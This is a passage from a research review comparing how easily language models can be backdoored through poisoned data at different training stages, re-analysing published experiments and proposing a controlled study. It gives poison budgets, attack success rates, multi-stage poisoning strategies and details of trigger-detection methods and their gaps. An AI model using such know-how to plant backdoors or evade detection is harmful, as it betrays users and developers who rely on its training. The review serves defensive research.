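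The Llama result is a problem for both versions. Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning, and training on about 100,000 harmless instructions afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The later data contained no harmful requests, so it gave the model no obvious reason to unlearn its response to them. Praise for a company planted in web comments also lost most of its effect after clean SFT, though the SFT data presumably contained little about that company.

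The amount of poison may explain part of this. Llama was trained on poisoned examples in one short phase, and on far fewer of them than the roughly 500,000 documents in the agent experiment. The stage may also matter, since a backdoor from fine-tuning might be less firmly established than one from pretraining, but it can't be the full explanation because Hubinger and colleagues planted lasting backdoors through fine-tuning.

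To test the coverage explanation properly, researchers could fine-tune three copies of one poisoned model on different clean datasets of the same size. One dataset would contradict the payload, another would include similar requests, and a third would be unrelated to both. If the explanation is right, the backdoor should fade fastest in the copy trained on the contradicting data. Developers could also use the result without knowing any attacker's trigger. For example, someone building a terminal agent could add setup requests where the correct response is to refuse to run a script from an unknown address.

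## What do experiments that poison several stages of one pipeline find?

Sanderson and colleagues planted the same backdoor in three kinds of training data (SFT examples, DPO pairs and reward-model pairs) and tested all the finished models the same way. Only the DPO poison worked on its own. The SFT and reward-model poisons each had almost no effect by the end of training, but together they were very effective in the larger models.

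Most comparisons between stages rely on separate studies with different payloads, models and tests. This experiment avoids much of that problem, though nobody appears to have repeated it. Fu and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on a smaller scale, with another payload, and found SFT easier to poison.

### One backdoor in three datasets

The models were Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The attack was meant to make them comply with harmful requests when the prompt ended with a trigger, which was an ordinary English sentence. In the SFT data, the researchers added the trigger to harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, they added the trigger and swapped the labels on the two responses.

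The preference pairs came from the same Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. It holds about 42,500 pairs, so a 1 percent poison rate is about 425 pairs. SFT poison rates are percentages of the 4,500 refusals in the SFT data, so 1 percent is only 45 examples.

The researchers gave each model 250 harmful requests with the trigger and counted an attack as successful if the model agreed to help, even if its response contained no harmful detail. They therefore also scored the responses with a clean reward model, which tends to give lower scores to more detailed harmful answers.

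The test requests came from the same source as the SFT refusals. This gives SFT poison an advantage, because preference poison has to carry over to a different kind of prompt.

### Each stage on its own

SFT poison worked well until the models went through clean preference training. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90 percent immediately after SFT. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought the rate close to zero in models of every size. In Qwen3 1.7B, even 4 percent SFT poison had no effect after clean DPO.

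The clean preference data probably removed the backdoor so thoroughly because it taught the model to prefer less harmful answers, the opposite of what the backdoor made it do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the preference pairs had little to do with terminal commands, and DPO barely affected the planted command.

Poisoning only the DPO data in Qwen3 1.7B gave the backdoor a 92.8 percent success rate when 1.5 percent of the pairs were poisoned, and 100 percent when 2 percent were. No further training followed, so this result doesn't show whether the backdoor would persist through later stages. Poisoning only the reward model's data left the success rate near zero, even with 5 percent of the pairs (about 2,100) poisoned.

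### Dividing the poison between SFT and DPO

A small amount of SFT poison reduced the amount of DPO poison needed. The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B, with counts calculated from the dataset sizes.

| SFT poison | DPO poison | Total poisoned items | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent (180 examples) | None | 180 | 0 percent |
| 2 percent (90 examples) | 0.5 percent (about 210 pairs) | About 300 | 60.8 percent |
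| 0.5 percent (about 22 examples) | 1 percent (about 425 pairs) | About 450 | 100 percent |
| None | 1.5 percent (about 640 pairs) | About 640 | 92.8 percent |
| None | 2 percent (about 850 pairs) | About 850 | 100 percent |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does better by dividing it between SFT and DPO. They compare poisoning 0.5 percent of the SFT data and 1 percent of the DPO data with poisoning 1.5 percent of the DPO data alone, and treat both as a budget of 1.5 percent. But these are percentages of different datasets, so adding them doesn't measure the amount of poison. The comparison favours the divided attack more when poisoned items are counted, because it used about 30 percent fewer of them and still reached a higher success rate. It also reached a high success rate earlier in DPO training.

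Counting poisoned items has the opposite effect on another of their comparisons. The attack that poisoned 2 percent of the data at SFT and 0.5 percent at DPO used about 300 items, against 450 for the other attack, although they describe it as a larger budget that achieved less. Its lower success rate is therefore not evidence that the attacker divided the poison badly.

The gap between 92.8 and 100 percent also amounts to only 18 of the 250 test prompts. Another training run might give a different gap, so the evidence that SFT poison helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of dividing it.

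### Why SFT and reward-model poison worked together

In the larger models, poisoning 2 percent of the SFT data and 5 percent of the reward model's data together produced a strong backdoor, although neither did alone. In Llama, about 22 poisoned SFT examples were enough to make scores with the trigger clearly different from scores without it, provided the reward model was also poisoned.

The formula for PPO's ideal result, from which DPO is derived, suggests why both were necessary. For a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *s* to the same prompt, it gives

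π(*h*)/π(*s*) = [π_SFT(*h*)/π_SFT(*s*)] · exp[(*r*(*h*) − *r*(*s*))/β].

The first factor depends on the SFT model and the second on the reward model. As an invented example, suppose the poisoned SFT model gives a harmful answer to 90 percent of triggered prompts, and the clean one does so once in 100,000. A clean reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points below the refusal, and a poisoned one scores it 2 points above. With β = 0.3, the value used in the PPO experiments, the formula gives these results:

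| SFT data | Reward-model data | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | 1.1 percent |
| Clean | Poisoned | 0.8 percent |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | More than 99.9 percent |

Poisoning only the reward model is even less likely to work with real PPO, because a clean SFT model would rarely generate a harmful answer for the reward model to reward.

Some of DPO's apparent vulnerability compared with PPO may come from the training settings. The DPO experiments used β = 0.1. In the same PPO calculation, that value makes the reward model's 2-point preference multiply the odds of a harmful answer by about 485 million, compared with about 790 when β is 0.3. Poisoning the reward model alone would then succeed in the example, if PPO ever found the harmful answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made DPO easier to poison. The DPO runs also updated all the model's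 parameters, while the PPO runs trained only a small added set.

Baumgärtner and colleagues found a similar dependence on both models when they used Best-of-N to make a model mention a chosen company or group. Their attacks generally succeeded only if the poisoned reward model preferred the planted response over a good ordinary one at least 82.8 percent of the time. In the one exception, the rate was 71.4 percent, and the finished model mentioned the target in 11.2 percent of its answers. They always poisoned the SFT data as well, so the threshold might be higher for an attacker who could poison only the reward model.

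Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even with 10 percent reward-model poison. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the attack works only on models above a certain capacity. This is possible, but nothing in the formula obviously explains it, and the evidence comes from one small model. A caption in the paper labels a set of successful combined attacks as Qwen3 1.7B results. This is probably a labelling error, since the text describes that model as resistant and a separate test found the same.

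### What happens when a clean stage comes between

The researchers also trained Llama and Qwen3 8B with SFT, then DPO, then PPO, and poisoned 5 percent of the reward model's training data in every run. The result depended on which earlier stages they had also poisoned.

| Stages with poison | Result after PPO |
|---|---|
| SFT and reward model | Clean DPO largely removed the backdoor, and reward-model poison did not bring it back |
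| DPO and reward model | The backdoor remained |
| SFT, DPO and reward model | The backdoor remained |

This result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. They base the claim on two-stage runs in which SFT poison worked once they also poisoned the preference data. But those models never went through clean preference training, so their backdoors may never have been inactive. In the three-stage run, the model went through clean DPO before the later poison, which failed to revive the backdoor. The backdoor may still have left a trace that a stronger attack could use, but these experiments don't show one.

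The three-stage runs also don't include DPO poisoning followed by PPO with a clean reward model. Whenever DPO was poisoned, it was either the last stage or followed by another poisoned stage. It is therefore unknown whether a DPO backdoor would survive the kind of clean training that removed the SFT backdoor, and this matters for any ranking of the stages.

### Is it misleading to test one stage at a time?

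Sanderson and colleagues found that SFT poison and reward-model poison work together, though each can appear harmless when tested alone. They call this the "single-attacker illusion". For example, a developer who poisoned only the SFT data in a test could see the backdoor disappear after PPO and wrongly conclude that SFT poison is harmless.

This is a good argument for testing combinations in pipelines that use PPO. It is weaker for DPO, where an attacker who poisoned 1.5 percent of the pairs succeeded 92.8 percent of the time. Testing that stage alone would have revealed a serious problem, although the paper's abstract describes each attacker as seemingly negligible.

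The strongest combined attacks also used the same trigger at every stage, so they represent one attacker or several who had agreed on a trigger. In a separate test, the researchers simulated independent attackers by giving the poison at each stage its own trigger. For Llama, they poisoned 1 percent of the SFT refusals and 1 percent of the DPO pairs, then averaged the clean reward model's scores. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

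| Trigger in the prompt | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|
| None | 1.14 |
| SFT trigger | 0.44 |
| DPO trigger | −5.23 |
| Both | Close to the result for the DPO trigger alone |

The DPO attacker succeeded without much help, and the SFT attacker achieved little. With PPO and 3 percent of the reward model's training data poisoned, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the reward-model trigger had almost none. The main PPO experiments used 5 percent, so the lower rate may partly explain these weak effects. Even so, there is little evidence that uncoordinated attackers who poison different stages would help each other.

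One attacker could still poison two stages with the same trigger through a single dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that developers often use public preference data twice, first for SFT on the preferred responses and then to train the reward model on the full pairs.

### Why did Rando and Tramèr's attack succeed?

Poisoning only the reward model failed in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment at a 5 percent rate, which was enough in Rando and Tramèr's. The two experiments were only partly alike.

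| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | About 42,500 Anthropic pairs about harmlessness | The same dataset |
| SFT data | Preferred responses from Anthropic's data, including the poisoned ones | 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 refusals, without poison when they tested the reward model alone |
| Language models | Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters | Llama-3 with 8 billion, Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion |
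| Test prompts | 224 from Anthropic's test set | 250 from the source of the SFT refusals |
| Measure of success | Scores from a clean reward model | Compliance, and scores from a clean reward model |

The preference data can't explain the disagreement. Model size is an unlikely explanation because Llama-3 8B is between the two Llama 2 models in size. The measure of success is also an unlikely explanation, since Llama-3 showed no difference in clean reward-model scores unless both the SFT data and the reward model were poisoned.

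The SFT data are the most likely cause. Rando and Tramèr also used poisoned SFT data, so their main experiment is closer to the combined attack that worked for Sanderson and colleagues than to the reward-model attack that failed. Their attack similarly needed both poisoned SFT data and a poisoned reward model, since SFT on the poisoned data alone did not produce a general backdoor.

However, Rando and Tramèr say their attack also works with clean SFT data, though they give no figures. If they are right, the kind of clean data may matter. Their SFT data came from a dataset in which even the preferred response is sometimes only the less harmful of two bad answers. A model trained on it may occasionally write something harmful during PPO, which the poisoned reward model can then reinforce. A model trained on 4,500 explicit refusals may hardly ever write anything harmful.

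Wang and colleagues made a model give longer answers by poisoning only the reward model's data, which provides some support for this explanation. Since reward-model poison alone can change a finished model, the failure in the newer experiment may be specific to behaviours that the SFT model almost never produces.

The choice of test prompts may also have contributed. Rando and Tramèr tested their models on prompts like those in the poisoned preference data, whereas Sanderson and colleagues used prompts like those in the SFT data. But DPO poison reached 100 percent on the SFT-like prompts too, so the effect of poisoned preferences can carry over to such prompts.

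Researchers could run the PPO attack with clean and poisoned versions of each group's SFT data, then test every model on both sets of prompts. This would show whether the SFT data or the prompts matter more.

### The same payload through SFT and DPO

Fu and colleagues also tried their content injection attack, which makes a model mention a chosen subject, at the SFT stage. They used the same source dataset for both stages. The figures are percentage-point increases in mentions over a clean model, averaged over four subjects.

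| Model | SFT poison | DPO poison |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 95.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 96.7 | 81.9 |

SFT poison was more effective than DPO poison for every model and subject. The gap was sometimes very large. In Llama-3, SFT poison raised mentions of Tesla by 94.8 points, while DPO poison raised them by 5.6 points.

The way the poisoned pairs were made probably explains part of this. Each pair consisted of the response that annotators had already preferred, with a mention of the subject added, and the unchanged rejected response. The preferred response was usually better in other ways, so a model could learn to favour it without learning anything about Tesla. SFT trained the model to reproduce the whole response, including the mention.

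In the label-swapping attack used by Sanderson and colleagues, the two responses in each pair differ mainly in how harmful they are, which gives DPO a clearer signal. This may be one reason the attack worked so well with relatively few pairs.

Fu and colleagues do not say whether clean preference training followed the SFT poison. If it didn't, their SFT figures are comparable to the success rate of over 90 percent that Sanderson and colleagues measured right after SFT, before clean training removed the backdoor. If it did, the figures would be evidence that SFT poison can survive preference training, perhaps because ordinary preference data discourage harmful answers but not mentions of Tesla.

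### What ranking do these experiments support?

Sanderson and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests at three training stages. DPO was the most vulnerable stage if the attacker could poison only one and clean preference training followed SFT. SFT is probably easier to poison than DPO if it is the last stage, as when a small firm fine-tunes a finished model with SFT and then deploys it. With SFT last, 90 examples gave a success rate above 90 percent, while the DPO attack needed about 640 pairs for a similar result.

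The ranking comes from one group's experiments with a simple trigger in models of at most 8 billion parameters. It leaves out pretraining, and the researchers suggest studying how pretraining interacts with later poison as future work. Pretraining poison may persist even though SFT poison disappeared, since the planted command in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lasted through three clean stages.

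## Why can results from different stages not be ranked against each other?

Sanderson and colleagues could rank supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO because they used the same backdoor, models and test for both. No such experiment includes pretraining, so adding it to the ranking requires comparing separate studies. Those studies differ in the units they use to count poison, the payloads they plant, and how and when during training they measure success. Any of these differences can change which stage looks easiest to poison.

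### Documents, tokens, examples and percentages

The table describes four attacks in three different units. The token figures for SFT and DPO are upper limits, calculated from the longest input the training settings allowed, and the real figures are probably much lower.

| Attack | Poisoned items | Poisoned tokens | Share of the stage's data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13-billion-parameter model, pretraining | 250 documents | About 420,000 | 0.00016 percent of tokens | Reliable at the end of pretraining |
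| Shell command, 4-billion-parameter model, pretraining | 2,500 documents | About 500,000 | 0.0005 percent of tokens | 1.4 percent on Pass@32 after clean post-training |
| Compliance with harmful requests, SFT | 90 examples | At most 92,000 | 0.37 percent of examples | Over 90 percent just after SFT |
| Compliance with harmful requests, DPO | About 640 pairs | At most 660,000 | 1.5 percent of pairs | 92.8 percent after DPO |

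SFT looks easiest to poison if we count poisoned items, but pretraining looks easiest if we measure their share of the data, because the poisoned share in the gibberish attack was more than 2,000 times smaller than in the SFT attack.

A percentage also means little unless the paper says what it is a percentage of. Sanderson and colleagues' 2 percent SFT rate is a share of the 4,500 refusals alone. They don't give the size of their preference dataset, but it is public, and *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) splits the same data into 42,000 training pairs, 500 validation pairs and a separate test set. One percent is therefore 420 pairs, or 425 if the validation pairs are included.

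This makes the "total budget" of 1.5 percent in Sanderson and colleagues' comparison hard to interpret. It could mean about 68 poisoned items if it all goes to SFT, about 450 if the attacker poisons 0.5 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the pairs, or about 640 if it all goes to DPO. Those are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.95 percent of the 67,000 items in the two datasets combined.

Converting between units can also introduce mistakes. Souly and colleagues write that an attacker could manipulate 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which they convert to 0.27 percent of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. But the 6.5 percent comes from Carlini and colleagues, whose figure was a share of articles, not tokens. The conversion also implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4 percent of Dolma. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so the same calculation would give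 0.0026 percent for that mix. Differences between the datasets may explain some of this hundredfold gap.

### A formula that seems to count batches

Souly and colleagues fitted one formula to their Pythia pretraining results and another to their Llama fine-tuning results, defining *β* in both as the number of poisoned samples. If that definition were right, an 80 percent success rate would take about 3 poisoned samples in pretraining and about 30 in fine-tuning, so pretraining would be ten times easier to poison.

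The Pythia formula matches the experiments only if *β* counts whole batches of 1,024 sequences. With that definition, an 80 percent success rate takes about 3,300 poisoned sequences, so pretraining looks about a hundred times harder to poison than SFT.

That isn't a fair comparison either, because one payload was German text and the other was harmful answers. Poisoning Pythia also took more samples when they were packed densely into batches, and a fully poisoned batch is as dense as possible.

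Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor both by continuing Pythia's pretraining and by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo. Even with the same payload, changing the unit of measurement reverses which stage appears more vulnerable.

| Unit | Pythia, pretraining | GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples for a high success rate | About 4,100 | 50 to 90 |
| Gradient steps on poison | About 4 | 50 to 90 |

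The two rows differ because the fine-tuning runs used a batch size of 1, so each poisoned example had its own gradient step. Pretraining needed at least 45 times as many poisoned examples as fine-tuning, but less than a tenth as many steps. The number of examples probably matters more to an attacker, who can't control how a developer arranges batches. As Souly and colleagues suspect, the number of steps may matter more for how a model learns the backdoor.

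### Payloads and measures of success

Comparisons are difficult even within pretraining. The gibberish attack and the 2,500-document command attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used similar numbers of poisoned tokens, but the gibberish attack worked reliably and the command attack hardly worked at all. The command attack used ten times as many documents, each about 200 tokens long instead of 1,680. It therefore had far more poison if the number of documents is what matters, but about the same amount if the number of tokens is.

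The harder payload and the clean post-training could each explain the gap. The researchers tested the command at the end of pretraining, where it scored 0.1 percent, but a base model can't follow the chat format of their test prompts. There is therefore no good point in training at which to compare the two studies.

The studies also measure success on different scales. Souly and colleagues report an average increase in perplexity, which can't be converted into the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded. An average increase of 200 might mean that every output was moderately garbled, or that a fifth were extremely garbled and the rest normal.

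Success rates look comparable but often aren't, because some studies allow several attempts per prompt. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Success rates cannot be compared directly when studies allow different numbers of attempts per prompt. The 2,500-document command attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of prompts with 32 attempts at each, but only 0.07 percent of individual outputs contained the command. Guo and colleagues allowed eight attempts per prompt in their attack on RLVR. A 64 percent success rate on their measure could correspond to anything from 12 percent of individual outputs, if all prompts were equally vulnerable, to 64 percent, if some prompts always worked and others never did. That rate is therefore not comparable to a DPO result based on one output per prompt.

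Studies also define a harmful answer differently. Tan and colleagues got a bare "Sure" from GPT-3.5-turbo. That would probably count as a success for Sanderson and colleagues, who count agreement, but not for researchers who require harmful content.

Finally, results depend on when researchers measure them and on chance. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor was more than 90 percent effective before clean preference training and almost completely ineffective after it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, three runs of the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger differed only in their random seed. Their Pass@32 scores ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 percent at the end of pretraining, so a single run tested at that point could have made the attack look either weak or strong. After SFT, the scores ranged only from 83.8 to 97.7 percent.

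### Training settings, models and attackers

Learning rates differ a great deal between stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the peak rate was 0.001 in pretraining and 0.000001 in DPO, a thousandfold difference. Sanderson and colleagues used a rate of 0.000005 for DPO and 16 times that for PPO, partly because their PPO runs trained only a small added set of parameters. When Souly and colleagues changed the learning rate sixteenfold within fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed went from 20 to 90. A gap of that size between two stages could therefore come entirely from training settings.

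Using the same learning rate everywhere wouldn't solve this. A rate that suits pretraining could ruin a model in DPO, and the same rate has different effects under different training objectives. Researchers have to choose between measuring how vulnerable a stage is as developers normally run it and measuring how vulnerable its training objective is in itself. Developers need the first measurement, and I expect most readers to interpret published claims about "vulnerable stages" that way, but a claim about why DPO is weaker than PPO needs the second.

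A 2023 result for one stage and a 2026 result for another may also differ mostly because the tests used different models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested published attacks on the same models and hardware, and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with size. One attack plants a backdoor in one language so that it also works in others. Earlier work reported near-perfect transfer in larger models, but the attack failed entirely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Attacks that edit a model's parameters directly worked on older models but were much less effective on newer ones.

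Attackers in these studies also know and control very different things. The attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* can add documents to the corpus but knows nothing about the model or its later training. Pathmanathan and colleagues' strongest DPO attack assumes access to the whole dataset and a model close to the victim's. In He and colleagues' list of published attacks, sorted by these assumptions, the pretraining and instruction-tuning attacks assume partial access to the data and none to the model, while some attacks on preference training and later fine-tuning assume complete control of both. The list also puts *Sleeper Agents* under pretraining, although Hubinger and colleagues planted those backdoors by fine-tuning, so using the list as evidence about pretraining would be misleading.

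### Why has nobody run the comparison?

The obvious explanation is how much compute each stage takes. These figures are for one 4-billion-parameter model in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. A processor-hour is one H200 chip running for one hour.

| Stage | Time and processors | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.5 days on 16 | 1,728 |
| SFT | 7.7 hours on 8 | 62 |
| DPO | 25 minutes on 8 | 3 |
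| GRPO | 9 hours on 4 | 36 |

Pretraining takes about 94 percent of the total. Researchers studying DPO poisoning can also start every run from the same clean checkpoint, whereas testing each new dose of poison in pretraining requires another full pretraining run. This is probably why most groups study the later stages.

But the compute required can't be the whole explanation. The main experiments in that paper covered three model sizes, two triggers and two ways of writing the poison, with three runs of each combination. Pretraining those 36 models took about 34,000 processor-hours, which would have been enough for a reasonable comparison between stages.

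Results are also hard to compare because separate studies seldom use the same payload. Much of the research on later stages uses compliance with harmful requests, which researchers can't measure in a base model. Souly and colleagues explain that anyone who plants this payload in pretraining must finish pretraining and then add safety training before testing it. Researchers could instead use a payload that is abnormal at every stage, but most of these make the output collapse, as gibberish does. They therefore tend to choose a payload that suits the stage they study.

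Souly and colleagues propose language switching as a common benchmark. It is easy to score, it requires more of the model than producing nonsense, and the score depends little on how capable the model is. This seems a good choice, though a backdoor that switches the model's language may not behave like one that has to overcome safety training.

Undisclosed training data make it hard to apply any result to a commercial model. He et al. point out that large developers, including those that release their models' parameters, such as Meta, usually don't disclose their pretraining or post-training datasets. Without knowing a dataset's size, outsiders can't convert a poison rate into a number of poisoned examples.

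*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that earlier reviews offer no systematic comparison across phases and no unified experimental setup, "making fair comparison across phases and methods difficult to achieve". Its own experiments help, but its phases are before, during and after fine-tuning, and it counts both SFT and RLHF as fine-tuning. It leaves out pretraining poisoning because the resources, attackers and defences are too different. That is a reasonable limit for a survey, but the comparison between pretraining and fine-tuning is the one most needed.

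Most attack experiments also leave out defences. Researchers usually add the poison to already cleaned data, and they rarely check whether anyone could find the backdoor in the finished model. The survey's tests suggest that leaving out defences could affect a ranking, because defences designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Can anyone find the backdoor after training?

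If developers could reliably detect poison from one stage but not from another, the stage with detectable poison would be less vulnerable in practice, even if an attack there needed very little poison. Research on detection is growing quickly, but it hasn't yet compared stages.

Rando and colleagues ran a competition in 2024 to find planted triggers. They used RLHF to train five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, each with a different trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving more harmful ones lower scores.

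Summed over the five models, the average scores were 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 entries scored −33.4 and the second-best −29.7, while five scored above zero. The second-best entry found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another.

Both leading teams used the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. All five models came from the same base, so a token that appeared in one model's trigger should have an unusually different embedding in that model. For each token *t*, the teams measured the distance

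‖*v*ᵣ(*t*) − *v*ₛ(*t*)‖,

where *v*ᵣ and *v*ₛ are its embeddings in two of the models. For four of the models, the winning team used this to cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62, which made a random search practical.

The competition was easier than real detection in several ways. The organisers had poisoned 25 percent of the preference data, or about 10,500 pairs, to make the backdoors strong. Teams knew that every model had a backdoor, and they received hints about the triggers. There were no clean models, so the results don't measure false alarms. False alarms are a concern because a search for strings that produce harmful answers can find some that nobody planted. For one model, the winning string shared no tokens with the real trigger and produced even more harmful answers than the trigger did.

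Rando and colleagues also warn that a defender is unlikely to have several sister models to compare. This is true of someone who downloads a finished model, but a developer normally has checkpoints from before and after each stage of its own training and could compare embeddings across SFT or DPO. Pretraining has no earlier clean checkpoint, so this method might work better against poison added after pretraining.

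A newer method could have the opposite bias. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in 2026, samples text from a suspect model to try to recover memorised poison. It then looks for recurring strings and tests whether they change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20 percent. The scanner also found working triggers in most of the six models trained to write insecure code.

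Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token in a poisoned document, including the trigger. Under the standard SFT and DPO objectives, the model learns to predict only the response, and the trigger is usually in the prompt. So in principle, a scanner that relies on memorised triggers should find pretraining poison more easily than an equal amount of poison added during SFT or DPO. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a few hundred documents among billions may leave too little trace to find.

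The scanner may also struggle with triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 samples from the model related to the backdoor. The test covered only one backdoor and only the sampling step, but *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes triggers based on changing or abstract features as hard to detect.

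A developer may be able to catch a backdoor in use without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work on simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to flag when a backdoor is about to take effect. In controlled tests, they scored a case where the backdoor was about to take effect above an ordinary case more than 99 percent of the time.

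*ToxScreen* (2026) provides a larger test set of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It varies the attacker's goal, the kind of trigger and the poison rate, and scores each defence on whether it recovers the trigger. Some of the poisoned models also had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak even when the trigger was absent, so ordinary testing may sometimes provide a warning sign. A similar set with the same backdoor inserted at different training stages would show whether accounting for detection changes how the stages rank.

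### What would a fair experiment look like?

A fair experiment would plant the same backdoor in otherwise identical models, at a different stage in each. Language switching is the most practical payload because the same English question with a trigger and the same German answer could be used in pretraining, SFT and DPO. The pair could appear as a document in pretraining and as an example in SFT. In DPO, the German answer could be the preferred response to the question, with an English answer as the rejected one.

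| | Choice |
|---|---|
| Keep the same | Model, clean data at every stage, training recipe, trigger, payload, test prompts, scoring rule and attacker's knowledge |
| Vary | The poisoned stage, and the number of poisoned items (for example 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000) |
| Repeat | Three random seeds for every combination, plus three clean models |
| Measure | Share of single outputs in German, with and without the trigger, after every stage |
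| Report | Poisoned items, tokens, share of the dataset, number of exposures and gradient steps on poison |

Each stage should use the learning rate and number of passes that produce the best clean model, because developers would use those settings. The clean data should not single out German answers for correction, because that would make the later stages a defense against a known attack. The main result would be the number of poisoned items needed for a 50 percent success rate in the finished model, with a range showing the variation between seeds.

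This design needs 48 models but only 18 pretraining runs, because the SFT and DPO attacks can start from the three clean models. At the speeds reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the design would take about 16,000 processor-hours with 1.7-billion-parameter models or 35,000 with 4-billion-parameter models. The larger size is worth the extra processor time if the researchers also want to test PPO, since Sanderson and colleagues' PPO attack failed completely on their 1.7-billion-parameter model.

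Using the same demonstrations as poison at every stage could make pretraining look safer than it is, because pretraining poison worked much better when it stated a rule than when it demonstrated it. A second set of runs should use the best known attack for each stage, with the same limits on what the attacker knows. RLVR would need its own version, because its training data contain tasks and checks instead of answers to copy.

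The researchers could then pass the poisoned items through each stage's usual filters and count how many remain. They could also mix the finished models with clean ones and give them to a detection team that doesn't know which are which. If one stage needed the least poison in every unit and its backdoors were no easier to catch, it would be the most vulnerable to any attacker with equal access. If the order changed with the unit, the researchers would have to specify which attacker they meant, since someone who posts web pages and someone who writes training examples need very different amounts of effort to add one more poisoned item.
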